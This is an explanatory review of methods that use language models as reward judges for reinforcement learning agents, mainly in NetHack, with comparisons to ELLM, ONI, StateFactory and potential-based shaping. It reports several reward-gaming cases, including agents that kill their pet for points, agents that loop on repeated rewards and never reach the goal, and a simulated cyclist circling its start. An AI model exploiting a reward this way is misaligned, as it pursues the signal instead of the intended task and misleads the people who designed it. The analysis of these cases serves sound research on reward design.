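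r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

If the staircase message has a rescaled score of 1.6, the agent earns 1.6 the first time it sees the message in a game, 0.2 the second time and about 0.06 the third. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.2, so the agent can't earn more than about 1.9 from this message in one game, however often it returns to the staircase. If the stone message falls below the median, bumping into walls earns nothing.

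Because the cut at the median sets lower rewards to zero, a message that the judge rated as very bad gets the same reward as one it rated as slightly dull. The agent therefore receives positive rewards from the judge but hardly any penalties.

In the last phase, an agent learns by trial and error with a standard algorithm. Its total reward is a weighted sum:

r_total = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_ext

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, such as points in the game. Both weights were 0.1 when the task was to maximise the score. To find out what the judge's opinions could achieve alone, the researchers set α₂ to zero.

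### Which messages scored high and low

Klissarov and colleagues held some messages out of the network's training and ranked them by score. The table shows some from the top and bottom of the ranking under the default prompt.

| Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|
| The door opens. | Thump! |
| You descend the stairs. | You kick the kitten. The kitten jumps, nimbly evading your kick. |
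| You find a hidden passage. | You swap places with your kitten. |
| You kill the newt! | This orange is delicious! You feel weak now. |
| It's a wall. | Really attack Sneem? |

Most of these judgments would make sense to a person who had never played the game. Kicking a kitten is unpleasant, and opening a door or finding a hidden passage leads somewhere new. Many of the highest scores went to events that, like the door and the passage, bring no immediate gain but make later progress more likely. Other judgments depend on the goal. Killing a newt is good only if killing monsters counts as progress, as it did in the default prompt given to the judge.

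A few scores are hard to defend. Finding a wall shouldn't be among the best things that can happen to a player. Swapping places with a kitten is harmless, since it only means the character has walked past its pet. In another message near the top, the character hits a young black naga and the naga bites back. Whether that is good news depends on the character's health, which the judge could not see.

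The researchers also noticed that the judge tended to prefer longer messages, and warned that this might make the reward worse. In the pair with the staircase, the preferred message had twelve words and the other had three, so a judge that considered only length would have given the same answer. Longer messages often report more events or useful objects, so a preference for them will often be correct by accident. But an agent trained on such a reward has some incentive to look for wordy messages, whatever they describe.

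### How the agents played

Klissarov and colleagues tested the reward on five tasks, training each kind of agent ten times on each task. They mainly compared agents trained with it to agents trained only on the task's own reward and to agents that also received a bonus for novelty. They calculated the bonus with Random Network Distillation, an established method that measures how unfamiliar an observation is by how badly a network predicts it.

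The first task was to maximise the game score. Agents trained only on the judge's preferences scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both rewards did better than either, while the novelty bonus helped little. To the researchers' knowledge, no agent trained only on an intrinsic reward had previously outperformed agents trained on the task's own reward in a complex task where that reward is fairly frequent.

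The agents' behaviour suggests why an agent could get more points by aiming at something other than points. Agents trained on the score headed straight down, because new levels bring points and contain gold. D'Oro explained in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that they then tended to get surrounded by enemies and die. Agents trained on the judge's opinions killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. Agents with both rewards used the same fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but they didn't live quite as long.

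Although the score is easy to read, it is evidently a poor reward to learn from, at least for this learning algorithm, because it makes a risky dash look better than preparation. Part of Motif's advantage therefore comes from the weakness of the score as a reward. Agents did best when Motif's reward and the score had similar weights. As the researchers increased the score's weight, performance tended to fall, until the agents did no better than those trained on the score alone.

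Three further tasks asked the agent to reach the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, with a reward of 50 given only on arrival. On the easiest of these, the judge's preferences sped up learning, but agents with the novelty bonus eventually succeeded more often. On the harder two, neither agents trained on the task's reward alone nor those with the novelty bonus ever succeeded. Motif's agents made significant progress even without the task's reward, and more with it. In the runs without it, the game continued after the agent reached the target level and ended only when the character died.

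These tasks suit the judge's preferences, since the judge gave high scores to opened doors, hidden passages and descended stairs. They would be harder if progress required actions that most messages make look unattractive. The fifth task, finding a character called the oracle, had a less straightforward result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes it among its anecdotes of AI systems that satisfied an objective in ways nobody intended.

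The character starts the game with a pet, which helps to kill monsters and can pick up objects. Most people wouldn't kill it unless the game forced them to, but an agent earns points for killing it and for later monsters that the pet would otherwise have killed. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of cases (± 0.63), compared with 33.4 per cent (± 25.14) for agents trained on the judge's opinions.

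Klissarov and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge's reward reflects a human intuition about pets. Low scores for kicking a kitten fit this reading. However, such messages earned zero, so an agent could learn from them only that harming a pet brought no reward, not that it was bad. Much of the drop in pet killings may have come from removing the points that made killing the pet worthwhile. An agent rewarded equally for every message would also lack that incentive, so counting how often it kills its pet would help separate the two explanations. An average of 33% of pets still died, and the spread around that average was very wide, at 25 percentage points.

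### How much came from the model itself

The judge's common sense does not explain all these results. The default prompt named kills, gold and stairs as signs of good play, which are largely the events that earn points in the game. An agent trained only on the judge's preferences therefore still received information about the score through the prompt. The messages also came from agents that the researchers had trained on the score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, objected that collecting messages this way assumes access to a frequent reward, which is often unavailable in tasks where the agent most needs help. It also requires an additional billion steps of play.

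Klissarov and colleagues partly answered this objection by varying the collection. Motif's performance dropped only slightly when they left out every pair with a message from a game that scored more than 700 points. It collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, but that left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the smaller amount of data could be the cause. The judge needs a varied set of messages, though evidently not ones from expert play, and agents that wander aimlessly near the entrance may not produce enough variety.

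The "zero-knowledge" prompt is a cleaner test of the model's own knowledge. It leaves out the sentence about kills, gold and stairs, so the model has to work out what good play is. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still achieved good scores, so the model had a useful idea of what was desirable without being told. Restoring the sentence improved the agents' scores significantly.

"Zero-knowledge" describes only the prompt, however, which still named NetHack and instructed the model to recall the game's goal. People have been writing about NetHack for decades, and Llama 2's training data evidently included some of this writing. When the researchers asked Llama 2 about the game before the experiment, it described the Amulet, the randomly generated dungeon and the permanent death of characters. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model from Google, answered the same question by calling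 NetHack a first-person shooter. Klissarov and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 had enough knowledge of the game to serve as a judge without special training, and suggested that models might need such training for unfamiliar games.

Comparing the two models was a sensible check before using hundreds of processor hours, but it is limited as evidence because the researchers did not train agents on FLAN-T5's preferences. We therefore don't know how much its lack of knowledge about NetHack would have affected the agents. A model could misidentify the kind of game and still prefer opening a door to bumping into a wall. The experiment also mixes two kinds of knowledge, since some of the judge's preferences rest on what people generally know about doors, keys and injuries, and others on what NetHack players have written about the game. Separating them would require a game absent from the model's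 training data, or a version of NetHack with its name hidden and its messages rewritten.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether the judge's preferences mattered much, by removing the language model and giving every message a value of 1. An agent might explore the dungeon quite well just by collecting different messages, because messages appear on a minority of screens, mostly when something happens, and the count makes each new message worth far more than a repeated one. In their three comparison tasks (the score, the fourth level and the oracle), neither this version nor any of the other methods they tried was competitive with Motif. Some of those methods made gains on the fourth-level task when they also received the task's reward, but none made meaningful progress on the oracle task.

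The judge's ranking therefore contributed something beyond the appearance of a message. This is a weak test, though, because an agent that values every message equally has as much reason to get bitten as to find a hidden door, so almost any sensible ranking would have an advantage over it. Zheng and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They rewarded agents for messages that resembled the words of the default prompt, without a judge. The agents came close to Motif's results on similar tasks, although this method could not distinguish opposite goals.

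If the judge's knowledge matters, a more knowledgeable judge should produce better agents. Klissarov and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 2 that had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained agents to reach the third level using the task's own reward combined with a reward based on one version's preferences. Agents succeeded more often when the judge was larger. The researchers took this as a sign that Motif would improve with better language models.

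Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with a newer family of models, Llama 3.1, and found no significant difference between judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the score and oracle tasks. They trained each kind of agent five times, which may be too few to detect a small difference, but the earlier gap between small and large judges was big enough to notice, including on the oracle task. The likely explanation, which Zheng and colleagues suggest, is that the newer small model already has enough knowledge to judge these messages. Their agents, like Motif's, also played only the beginning of the game, where the same few kinds of event recur, so a larger judge's knowledge of the deeper levels would have made little difference.

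Klissarov and colleagues used 500,000 labelled pairs for their main experiments, but say that 100,000 should roughly reproduce most of the results. This also suggests that the early game requires only modest knowledge, which any sufficiently informed model can supply. The improvement with model size in 2023 probably reflected how much knowledge the smaller Llama 2 models lacked, so it is weak evidence that today's far stronger models would produce much better players with the same method.

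### Steering an agent with a sentence

A judge's preferences are easier to change than a hand-written reward, because one only has to change the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the default advice with three other instructions, trained agents on each, and compared the results with those of the zero-knowledge prompt. Each instruction described what to prefer and ruled out competing aims. The judge that favoured gold, for example, was told never to prefer agents that fought or went down the dungeon.

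| Instruction | Change in the intended behaviour | 95% interval | Messages that rose in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer collecting gold | +106% gold | 64% to 157% | "You hear someone counting money." "The door resists!" |
| Prefer going down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% | "You find a hidden door." "You can see again." |
| Prefer combat | +150% kills | 140% to 161% | "You hit the newt." "The goblin hits!" |

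All three instructions worked. Two had large effects, but the effect on descents was much smaller, possibly because the judge already favored stairs and exploration without any instruction, leaving less to gain.

The messages that rose in the ranking better show how the judge interpreted its instructions. Hearing someone count money suggests that there is gold nearby, even though the character hasn't gained any. Recognizing a newt as an opponent requires knowing that newts are monsters in this game. In both cases, the judge needed knowledge that the instruction did not contain to connect the message with the goal. Less convincingly, the instruction to go down the dungeon also raised a message about the good luck that comes with a full moon and two messages about swapping places with a pet. Klissarov and colleagues think the judge took the swaps as a sign of quick movement.

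A follow-up, *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2025), used the same flexibility to build agents with several skills. A person describes each skill in ordinary language, and a language model's feedback supplies a separate reward for it.

The most troubling change came from the instruction to prefer combat, which made the reward encourage attacks on the pet. Under the default prompt, messages about attacking the pet ranked among the lowest. With the new instruction, the messages that rose the most included the game's question whether the player really wants to attack the little dog, as well as reports that a goblin had hit the character or a jackal had bitten it. The researchers attribute these changes to the prompt, which prescribes combat whatever the target.

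The judge was asked which message showed more progress towards a goal, so it rated helpfulness to a task, and moral acceptability mattered only as far as the goal left room for it. When the goal was a high score, its ratings apparently reflected ordinary attitudes towards animals, even though killing the pet brings points, but those attitudes no longer protected the dog when the goal was combat. A designer who wanted an aggressive agent that spared its pet would have had to add that condition to the prompt. Even then, because of the cut at the median, a low score for attacking the dog would only have removed the reward for it and would not have taught the agent to avoid it.

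## Other ways to ask for the judgement, and how much understanding they need

Motif's judge chose between two captions. Researchers have also had language models grade whole episodes, suggest goals, write the reward as a program, state a number, or label single events as helpful. These methods differ in what the model sees and what it has to understand to give a useful answer.

| Method | What the language model receives | What it returns |
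|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an episode | A description of the whole episode and of what the user wants | Yes or no |
| Goal suggestion | A caption of the current situation | Things worth doing next |
| Reward as code | A description of the task and the available measurements | A program that calculates the reward |
| Stated number | One caption or image | A score, for example from 0 to 5 |
| Helpfulness label | One caption | Helpful or unhelpful |
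| Pairwise preference | Two captions | The better one, or neither |

### A verdict on a whole episode

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 to train agents to behave as a particular user wanted. In their main task, an agent called Alice and a partner called Bob had to agree how to divide some books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each of them. A program turned each finished negotiation into text and asked GPT-3 whether Alice had negotiated in the user's preferred style. Alice received a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

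The researchers tried four negotiating styles. A stubborn Alice repeats the same proposal, a versatile Alice never repeats one, a competitive Alice ends up with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends up with fewer. They gave GPT-3 three sample negotiations per style, each with the right answer and a short explanation, but not these definitions. Agents rewarded using GPT-3's verdicts were 46 per cent more accurate on average than agents rewarded by a small classifier trained on the same three examples, and only 4 per cent less accurate than agents trained on the true definitions. The classifier would have needed hundreds more examples to label negotiations as accurately as GPT-3.

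In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Some people reject any share below 30 per cent, and others reject any share below 60 per cent. GPT-3 could label new proposals accurately after seeing one example with an explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32 per cent on average.

Kwon and colleagues also used classic two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, to test whether GPT-3 could apply well-known ideas like equality without being given examples. Stating the objective improved its labels by 48 per cent on average. The improvement was 36 per cent when they shuffled the payoffs so that familiar choices no longer had their usual consequences. They suspect that the standard versions were in GPT-3's training data. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels often did well even where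 the labels were incomplete, because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, whereas GPT-3 had to identify them all.

Most of these objectives are simple rules about points or repeated offers, which a few lines of code could check. The results therefore show that GPT-3 could infer a rule from very few examples, which is useful but requires little knowledge of what people want. A pilot study with ten users came closer to testing that knowledge. The users chose their own styles, including "polite" and "considerate", and picked and explained three examples. They rated the resulting agents at 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the reversed labels. An agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, so the comparison shows that training moved the agents towards the chosen styles but gives little evidence of how far.

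A single judgement per episode also gives the agent very little to learn from. That may be enough for a negotiation of at most 100 steps, but winning NetHack takes tens of thousands of steps, which makes credit assignment much harder.

### Goals suggested along the way

A model can give more frequent guidance by suggesting what to do next. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, called their version of this idea ELLM. At each step, a language model receives a caption of the agent's surroundings and a list of available verbs, and suggests some goals. The agent then acts, and a program writes a caption of what it did. A smaller language model turns the caption c and each suggested goal g into embeddings, E(c) and E(g), and the program measures how similar they are:

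similarity(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the highest similarity to any suggestion exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model has suggested chopping a tree. An agent that chops a tree might score 0.97 and receive that as its reward, while one that tries to drink the tree might score 0.7 and receive nothing. The program also discards goals that the agent has already achieved in the current episode, a step that Du and colleagues found essential.

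All of the judgement about what is desirable happens when the model suggests goals. The similarity only shows whether the agent has done what the model suggested, and a rough grasp of language may be enough for that.

Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The original game has a single "do" action, which means "eat" in front of a plant and "attack" in front of a zombie. The researchers replaced this action with combinations of verbs and nouns, so an agent could try to eat a zombie. Of the goals suggested by Codex, an OpenAI model, 64.9 per cent were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. Another 5 per cent, such as building a house, were impossible in Crafter, though most of these were reasonable ideas. The rest ignored the situation (13.6 per cent) or violated common sense (16.4 per cent).

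That is a high error rate for a source of common sense, but this method can tolerate many errors. If the model suggests something impossible, the agent usually earns nothing for trying it. Du and colleagues also used Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot has to work out where household objects belong. They report that ELLM agents covered more common-sense behaviours than other agents while training without a task reward, and usually did at least as well on specific tasks afterwards.

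### Code, numbers and comparisons side by side

Klissarov, the first author of *Motif*, later compared several of these methods directly. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, trained agents in four environments:

- MiniWob, a set of small web tasks such as ticking boxes, of which they chose five hard ones
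- the word-guessing game Wordle
- NetHack
- MetaWorld, where a simulated robot arm opens drawers, plays football and sweeps objects into a hole

Llama 3 judged the text environments. PaliGemma, a small open model from Google that accepts images, judged MetaWorld. The agents received no reward from the environment itself, so they relied entirely on the models' judgements.

Pairwise preference was the only method that produced a useful reward in all four. Agents trained on it scored 89.9 on average, against 86.3 for agents trained on rewards designed by people, although the first figure includes some extra training for PaliGemma.

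Asking for a number from 0 to 5 worked almost as well as pairwise preference in MiniWob, where episodes are short and don't vary much, but it did much worse in NetHack. A six-point scale is coarse, and if finding a staircase and killing a newt both get a 3, the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Rewarding agents for similarity to a description of the goal gave the worst results overall. A likely reason is that an agent can make progress towards a goal without its situation resembling that goal. In Wordle, a guess that contains no correct letters still rules out several, but its description looks nothing like a solved puzzle. ELLM partly avoids this problem by using the model to generate the next small step, which the agent's action can closely resemble.

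How well reward as code worked depended on whether the program had suitable measurements. It's easy to write a formula for the distance between a gripper and a drawer handle, but hard to write code that recognises every message that might be good news in NetHack. The researchers examined the method more closely in MetaWorld, where they varied the model and the help they gave it.

| Source of the reward | Model | Success without extra help | Success with extra help |
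|---|---|---|---|
| Code that uses images | GPT-4o | 0% | 79%, with an expert demonstration |
| Code that uses the robot's own sensor readings | GPT-4o | 5% | 76%, with background knowledge of the environment |
| Code that uses the robot's own sensor readings | Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10%, with background knowledge of the environment |
| Preferences based on images | PaliGemma | 72% | not tested in this comparison |

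With a strong model and enough help, code did as well as preferences, within the margins of error of 6 to 8 points on the best results. But a much smaller model could supply preferences without a demonstration or inside knowledge of the simulator.

It is less clear that the comparison itself helped. In the prompt for MetaWorld, the researchers asked PaliGemma whether each image in turn satisfied the task, rather than which of two images was better. The success in MetaWorld therefore doesn't show that comparing two situations is easier for a model than assessing one. Some of the benefit may come from fitting a reward model to many answers, which can average out individual mistakes.

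### When the judge has to look

In most of these experiments, somebody has already decided what is worth describing before the model judges it. NetHack generates its own messages, and Du and colleagues mostly relied on captions from the simulator. A model that works from images has to recognise what is happening before it can judge whether that is good.

PaliGemma could not always do this. On the sweeping task, agents trained on its preferences succeeded only 15 per cent of the time. The model also assigned low probability to captions of the scene, which suggested that it didn't understand the scene. Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images of the task and trained PaliGemma to reproduce them. About 100 captioned images were enough to greatly improve the agents' success rate, and PaliGemma's results on general tests of image reasoning fell only slightly.

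The captions described the images without indicating which was better, so the improvement suggests that PaliGemma could already recognize a swept table from a description but had trouble recognizing one in an image. This result comes from one task and one small model from 2024, but it is a reason to check an image-based judge's descriptions before attributing its bad judgements to its values.

### Labelling events while the agent learns

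Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that labels messages during training, so nobody has to collect them in advance. While the agent plays, a program sends some of the messages the agent encounters to a language model on a separate machine. The agent keeps playing while the model labels them, and the labels update the reward as they arrive.

The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 810,000 captions during a run of two billion steps, or roughly one caption every 2,500 steps. The run took 19 to 20 hours. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning these labels into a reward.

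- **Retrieval.** The model labels a single message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the label in a table. If the message appears again, the agent receives 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "unhelpful". A message without a label earns nothing.
- **Classification.** The model gives the same labels, but a small network learns to predict them. If it puts the probability of "helpful" above one half, the agent receives 1. This version can also reward messages that the model has never labelled.
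- **Ranking.** The model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

All three versions use Motif's count to shrink the reward for repeated messages. The researchers trained each kind of agent five times on four tasks: the game score, the third and fourth staircases, and the oracle.

Classification matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it was somewhat worse. Without any reward from the game, it beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and number of places explored). Retrieval was often close behind, although it is only a lookup table. Ranking had no significant advantage over classification, even though, unlike a yes-or-no label, it can distinguish a small success from a large one.

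This seems to conflict with the earlier comparison, in which preferences did far better in NetHack than single judgements. But in that comparison the model had to choose a number for each message, whereas here it only had to recognise messages that were "extremely helpful", and the prompt contained four worked examples. One explained why hearing someone count money is good news, a connection that Motif's judge had to make without help.

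Zheng and colleagues also measured how many labels the agents needed. When they kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval got much worse, but classification did about as well as before. Giving the language model four processors instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement. The agents evidently learned from a fairly small number of distinctions.

The choice of messages mattered more than their number for the ranking version. A run produces only about 70,000 different messages, and when the researchers sampled each one equally often, the agent failed to learn. They suspect that the network then saw too few examples of common messages, especially the blank one, which an agent sees constantly. A wrong score for the blank message affects much more of the game than a wrong score for a rare one.

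### How far matching words can get

Zheng and colleagues tested a method that uses no large language model. They based it on ELLM, but calling a large model for every observation would have been far too slow, so they used ready-made word embeddings instead. They added up the embeddings of all the words in a message, and did the same for the sentence about kills, gold and stairs in Motif's prompt. The agent's reward was the similarity between the two sums, divided by the usual count.

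This leaves out the part of ELLM that supplies common sense by suggesting goals suited to the situation. Still, the agents matched or came close to both ONI and Motif on the four tasks. A small Llama 3.1 judge had also done as well as a large one, so a deep understanding of the game probably doesn't explain the agents' success.

Without the count, the word-matching agents never succeeded on any of the three tasks in this test. The count is not enough by itself, however, because agents that valued every message equally were not competitive with Motif in the earlier experiments. The agents seem to need both a reward for events related to monsters, gold or stairs and an incentive not to repeat them.

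The difference between word matching and judgement appeared when the goals became more complicated. Zheng and colleagues trained agents on two opposite instructions, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold. The word-matching agents behaved almost identically under both. In a simplified case where only two words count, "gold" is (1, 0) and "kill" is (0, 1). Both instructions contain both words, so each adds up to (1, 1), and a message about either gold or killing has a similarity of about 0.71 to both instructions. The word "not" adds some numbers of its own but does not reverse the meaning of the word after it.

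ONI's agents, by contrast, collected more gold under one instruction and fought more under the other. This shows that the language model contributed something that word matching could not, but the researchers had made its task easier by relabelling the worked examples in its prompt to suit each goal. For the gold goal, they labelled killing a goblin as unhelpful and finding five gold pieces as extremely helpful, and for the combat goal they reversed the labels. The prompt therefore gave the model the right answers for some of the most common events. Motif's experiments with different instructions are better evidence, because those prompts contained no labelled examples and the agents still changed their behaviour.

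Early NetHack is thus useful for showing that frequent rewards for relevant events help an agent explore, and that a language model can supply such rewards from a written instruction, including one that forbids something. But it is a poor test of common sense, because the same few events recur and descriptions of the good ones tend to contain words like "kill", "gold" or "stairs", so a method with very little understanding can do well. A better test would use events that are good in some situations and bad in others, even when described in the same words.

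### Skills that need more context

*MaestroMotif*, by Klissarov and colleagues, trains an agent in five skills: exploring, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to find out whether an object is cursed. The skills need separate rewards because a staircase up is good for an agent trying to go up and bad for one trying to go down.

The researchers found that NetHack's messages alone did not give the judge enough context for such specific preferences, so they added the character's experience level, the dungeon level and what had changed over the previous 100 steps. A larger language model then wrote code that chose which skill to use at each point. The resulting agents attempted new tasks without further training, while the other learning agents trained separately on each task.

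| Place to reach | *MaestroMotif* | Motif | Similarity to the goal | Task reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Delphi, where the oracle lives | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Motif did better than the similarity reward here, which supports the view that harder tasks reveal differences that don't show up early in the game. But the margin was small in absolute terms because neither method did well. Most of the improvement came from dividing the task into skills. In the longest tasks, such as finding the Gnomish Mines, eating there once hungry and then travelling to Delphi, *MaestroMotif* succeeded in 7 to 25 per cent of attempts, while the other methods that could follow written instructions never succeeded.

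The division into skills also had to suit how the agent learned. When the researchers trained each skill in separate episodes, the agent did not learn to earn the reward for most of them. An agent can't learn to trade until it can survive long enough to find a shop, however accurately the judge assesses a sale.

### Describing the scene before scoring it

*MaestroMotif* gave the judge more information, while *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the information before scoring it. Its system, StateFactory, uses a language model to break a description into objects, each with attributes such as location and temperature. It does the same for the goal, and updates both lists as the agent acts. A small embedding model then compares the two lists to produce the score.

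Suppose the goal is to put a hot mug in a cabinet, and the mug is hot but still on the table. The system finds the object that best matches the mug in the goal and compares their attributes. If the temperature has a similarity of 1 and the location has a similarity of 0.3, the mug scores their average, 0.65. If the goal includes several objects, the reward is the average of their scores. Moving the mug to the cabinet raises the score, while changes to irrelevant objects should have no effect.

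Shen and colleagues tested the rewards on 2,454 recorded runs in five text environments, which covered household chores, science experiments, text adventures, online shopping and stacking blocks. Some runs came from experts or successful shoppers, and in these the correct reward rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the task progressed. Others came from random behaviour and had a correct reward of 0. The researchers measured the error as

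D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and correct rewards. A perfect prediction gives 0, an unrelated one about 0.71 and a reversed one 1.

| Method | Chores | Science | Shopping | Blocks | Text adventures | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
| The same language model, stating a number | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
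| Small model trained on all five environments | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |

On average, StateFactory was modestly better than a stated number, with an error of 0.297 compared with 0.322 (correlations of roughly 0.82 and 0.79). It did better at chores, science and shopping, but worse at stacking blocks and in text adventures, where tasks resemble a checklist and the model could apparently keep track of progress without help. Models trained on only one environment had average errors between 0.476 and 0.597, mainly because they did badly in the other four.

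The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When they compared the goal directly with the raw description of the scene, the error was 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.54 of a naive baseline that assumes steady progress. Summarising the relevant facts reduced the error to 0.43, separating the objects reduced it to 0.35, and separating their attributes reduced it to 0.30. These results help explain why similarity rewards did so badly in the 2024 comparison. Measuring similarity can work quite well once a language model has identified what matters in the scene, which is the step that needs most of the understanding.

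The quality of the language model clearly mattered here, unlike in early NetHack. Letting gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reason before it extracted the objects reduced StateFactory's error from 0.36 to 0.30. When Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, stated a number directly, reasoning reduced its error from 0.424 to 0.349. Understanding evidently matters more in these environments, perhaps because the model has to follow several objects through a series of changes.

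Shen and colleagues used the scores to help a language-model agent choose among its candidate actions. Its success rate rose from 34 to 56 per cent on household chores, from 23 to 35 per cent on science experiments and from 85 to 93 per cent on stacking blocks. They did not report the same test with the simpler stated numbers, so some of the gain may come from scoring the actions by any method.

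## Whether the judgement is a reward or a forecast

Motif's judge favoured messages such as "The door opens.", which are good news only because of what an open door usually leads to. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory, and note that researchers have seen people reward this way too. The judge that was told to prefer gold also favoured messages about doors, and they suggest this was because there might be gold behind them.

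Such answers are forecasts, so they resemble a value function more than a reward. This is unsurprising, since the prompt asked about progress towards the goal. The judge rewards the agent at the door, whereas a novelty bonus rewards it for seeing the new room, and the agent then has to work out that the door led there.

### How closely the scores track value

Klissarov and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 comparison of methods. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, they plotted the score that a reward model trained on a judge's preferences gave each step of an episode. The score peaked when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. An agent trained on these scores reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by a similar agent rewarded only at the goal.

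Rewards along the way can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn a task. Suppose the goal is ten correct actions away and the agent chooses at random among four actions at each step. It will succeed once in 4¹⁰ attempts on average, or roughly once in a million. If it also gets a reward after the fifth correct action, it can learn each half in about 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. Real agents don't learn this neatly, but the halfway reward shortens the distance over which they have to assign credit.

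The researchers also compared the scores with the value functions of agents at different stages of training, in three domains. The correlation rose as the agents improved, and it was higher than the correlation between the value functions and the environment's own reward. Part of the rise may occur because a poorly trained agent's value estimates are noisy and would correlate weakly with anything. The Wordle result avoids this problem because the researchers programmed a near-optimal player and estimated the value of each situation by averaging over simulated games. These estimates correlated almost perfectly with the judge-based scores. However, Wordle is a small and much-discussed puzzle, so this is probably close to the best case.

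### Paying for the same success many times

A good forecast can still be a bad reward. Suppose that picking up a key pays 0.5, because the judge likes keys, and that reaching the goal three steps later pays 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that picks up the key and finishes the task earns

0.5 + 0.9³ × 1 ≈ 1.23

If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, it can instead collect 0.5 on every second step for ever:

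0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The agent therefore does better by never opening the door. A more accurate judge would make this problem worse. For an agent that goes straight to the goal, the true value of holding the key is 0.9², or 0.81. If picking up the key gave a reward of 0.81, finishing would yield about 1.54 and looping about 4.26. The key is valuable because it leads to the goal, but the looping agent is rewarded for that future success each time it picks up the key, and it never reaches the goal.

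Agents have found such loops in practice. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the experiment in lecture slides on reward shaping (adding rewards to guide an agent).

Motif guards against this endless loop by counting repeated messages. Dividing the reward for the key by the cube of the number of times the agent has picked it up limits the loop's total reward to about 0.57. Even one extra pick-up lowers the agent's total reward, because it adds about 0.05 but delays the goal, which reduces the total by about 0.14.

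When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count in the task of maximising the game score, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing things it could not do. The judge's preferences encouraged it to seek out armour and weapons, as a sensible player would, but this version of the task gave it no action for using them. Motif otherwise worked well when its settings were changed, but it needed some form of count.

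### Paying for the change in the score

A count reduces the profit from a loop without removing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had a more exact remedy. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to a new situation s′:

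F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives F in addition to the task's own reward. If the potential is 0.5 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't, picking up the key gives F = 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and dropping it gives F = 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The drop comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45, and the two rewards sum to 0.

| How the agent is paid for the key | Finishing | Looping for ever |
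|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 1.23 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 divided by the cube of the count | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| Change in potential | 0.73 | 0 |

The 0.73 in the last row is only the discounted reward for the goal. The agent gains 0.45 for picking up the key, loses 0.05 on each of the next two steps for holding it without a rise in potential, and loses 0.5 when the episode ends. After discounting, these gains and losses add up to zero.

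The same cancellation happens in any episode. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T, each potential in between enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping lowers the total by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without this condition, an agent could gain by ending the episode in a situation with a high potential, because no later step would cancel the extra reward it received for getting there.

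Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward except a rescaling of the original can make a worse policy look best in some environment. The cyclist's circles are an example of this error.

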